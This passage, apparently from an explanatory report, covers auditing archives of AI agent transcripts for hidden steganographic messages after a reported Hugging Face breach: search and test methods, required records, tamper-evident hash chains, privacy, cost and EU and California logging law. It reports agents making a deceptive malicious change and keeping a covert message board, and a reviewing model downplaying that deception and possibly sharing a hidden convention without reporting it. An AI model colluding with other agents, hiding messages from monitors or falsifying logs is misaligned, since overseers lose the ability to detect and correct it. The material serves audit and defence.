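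Missed cases are harder to count. An auditor can plant known examples in a copy of the archive and see how many the search finds, as Provos and Honeyman did with their images. People can also read a random sample of the transcripts that the search did not flag. If they read 300 out of 1,200 and find nothing, up to 1% of the unflagged transcripts, or about 12, could still contain a missed case.

The tools also made mistakes that no single error rate captures. One tool missed a large amount of data while making a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Together they wrote more than 1,000 pages of analysis, often without highlighting the most important findings.

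GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. Its description of the malicious change to the Hugging Face repository did not clearly explain that the change was deceptive. A second copy, asked to review the case, suggested that the first might have made it sound too serious.

This is especially awkward because about 5% of the agents involved in the attack were GPT-5.6 Sol agents. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that the model had lied to them, but are not confident they would have noticed. In a search for steganography, a model from the same family might also share the hidden convention and choose not to report it.

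An auditor can reduce this risk by repeating part of the search with another company's model and comparing the results. People should also read the original passages behind any important claim. Neither precaution removes the risk entirely, since two models can make the same mistake and people can read only a small part of a large archive.

### Test the suspects

After the search, the auditor should have a list of suspicious texts short enough for more resource-intensive tests. Before running these tests, the auditor writes down the suspected rule and sets aside some unexamined transcripts.

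Paraphrasing usually takes the fewest resources of these tests. If a text seems to help one model more than another, the auditor can then measure the steganographic gap. Probes and other tests of activations come last because they need the original weights and, usually, labelled examples. The auditor should run every test on clean texts as well as suspicious ones, and the person judging the results should not know which are which.

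Not every suspicious text needs all these tests. If the server may have changed the model's choice of tokens, replay is quicker and more direct. If the auditor has found a written key, it makes sense to try it on the whole archive before measuring anything else. An explicit message, such as those on the agents' board, needs no test for steganography, but someone must read it and decide what to do.

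Some of these tests need the model that wrote the text. The internal model behind most of the Hugging Face attack is off limits even to OpenAI's researchers. But the company encrypted it rather than deleting it, so someone could in principle run it again in a secure setting.

### What must an archive contain?

An auditor can only run tests that the stored records allow. The table lists the main records, apart from the transcripts' visible text.

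| Record | What it is for |
|---|---|
| Exact tokens, including the chain of thought and markers that users don't see | Testing word choice and spacing, and recomputing activations |
| Full context, including system prompts, files and messages that the model read | Finding a key, and working out what each reader could have known |
| Temperature, other sampling settings and random seeds | Replaying the choice of each token |
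| Model version, weights and the software that ran them | Replay, clean comparison texts, and tests of readers and activations |
| Logs from tools, servers and networks | Finding missing or false entries in a transcript |
| Times and agent identities | Showing who could have read a message before acting |

Text takes up little space. If each token needs four bytes, a trace of five million tokens fills 20 megabytes, and 1,300 such traces fill 26 gigabytes. Activations take up far more. In a model with 80 layers and 8,000 numbers per layer, at two bytes each, they come to about 1.3 megabytes per token, or more than six terabytes for one five-million-token trace. It is usually better to keep one copy of the weights and recompute the activations when an auditor needs them.

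The archive should also show whether anyone has altered it. One common method uses a hash function, which turns a record of any length into a short fingerprint. Changing a single character in the record gives a different fingerprint. To protect the order of the records as well, the system includes the previous fingerprint each time:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, recordᵢ)

Here H is the hash function and hᵢ is the fingerprint after record i. If someone edits record 50, fingerprint 50 no longer matches, and neither does any fingerprint after it. An intruder with full access could recalculate all of these fingerprints, so the system should regularly send the latest one to an outside party. The auditor can then compare the archive with that party's copy.

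A chain of fingerprints shows only that a record has not changed since the system stored it. If an agent falsifies a tool's output before it reaches the log, the system will protect the false version. The archive therefore needs logs from several systems, at least some of which the agents cannot tamper with.

A log can name the wrong sender even when nobody has altered it. On July 13, after one agent had accidentally posted as another, agents on the board began to sign important messages with cryptographic keys. By the end of that day, 19 agents had posted keys and signed 429 messages. Like Simmons's prisoners, they wanted to know that a message was genuine. Their signatures could also help an auditor link messages to a single sender, but a developer should not depend on the agents for this. The system that runs them should attach its own identifier to every action.

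Cleaning up after an incident can destroy evidence. The agents' first message board disappeared when OpenAI rebuilt its package store in July, but OpenAI had preserved the old storage. The company's published timeline includes the first note on that board, from May 12. Anyone responding to a similar incident should copy the affected system before repairing it.

### What gets in the way

Many archives will never contain all of this. Some developers give their customers only a summary of a model's reasoning, or an encrypted version that customers can send back but not read. A summary has the same drawback as a paraphrase. The encrypted version is more useful to an auditor if the developer can still decrypt it, so a company that uses someone else's model should store it.

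Privacy limits what a company can keep. Chat logs contain medical questions, business secrets and other people's personal details, and European data protection law bars companies from keeping personal data longer than they need it. In 2025 a US court hearing a copyright case brought by The New York Times ordered OpenAI to preserve chats it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI objected on privacy grounds, and the duty to preserve new chats ended that September.

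A company could keep complete records of its own tests and agents for years while deleting most customers' chats after a short period. This would suit an auditor fairly well, since internal agents often have more freedom and fewer safeguards, as they did in July, but it would leave little evidence about messages in ordinary conversations. Removing names before storing a chat would only partly solve this, because it changes the text and could damage a hidden message. Keeping a fingerprint of a deleted chat would let someone confirm that a copy found elsewhere matches the original, but nobody can recover the chat from the fingerprint.

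Searching can cost far more than storage. Wijk and colleagues used $400,000 in computing credits, or roughly $300 per transcript, although part of that paid for analysing the message board. If the average transcript had five million tokens, one search of the whole set would have meant reading 6.5 billion. OpenAI first let the researchers process 40 million tokens a minute, so that search would have taken nearly three hours. It later raised the limit to 400 million, which would cut the time to about 16 minutes. An auditor without the developer's help might be unable to buy that much capacity.

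Agents may also pass information through their effects on shared systems, with no message in any stored text.

### What does the law require?

The EU's AI Act requires logs only for systems that it classes as high-risk, such as those used to select job applicants or assess credit. Article 12 requires these systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help people identify risks and monitor how the system works. Article 19 requires the provider to keep logs under its control for at least six months, and Article 26 places a similar duty on organisations that use the system. Other laws can require a longer or shorter period, especially where the logs contain personal data.

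These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, moves the date to December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, including recruitment and credit, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

Even then, a company could comply without keeping what an auditor needs to search for hidden messages. Article 12 does not require exact tokens, random seeds or model weights. Its only detailed requirements, such as recording when each use began and ended, apply to certain systems that identify people from their faces or other physical features. Six months is also short for this purpose. An auditor who learned of a new hiding method in 2028 could find that the company had lawfully deleted the relevant logs from 2026.

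California's law on advanced AI requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state but does not set a period for keeping transcripts. Reporting duties help an auditor only if the developer notices the incident and still has the records.

The rules may also leave out internal testing. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* notes that Europe's incident-reporting rules may not cover the model that did most of the work in the breach, and the same is probably true of the logging rules. The AI Act generally exempts research and testing before a system goes on the market, and OpenAI never intended to release that model.
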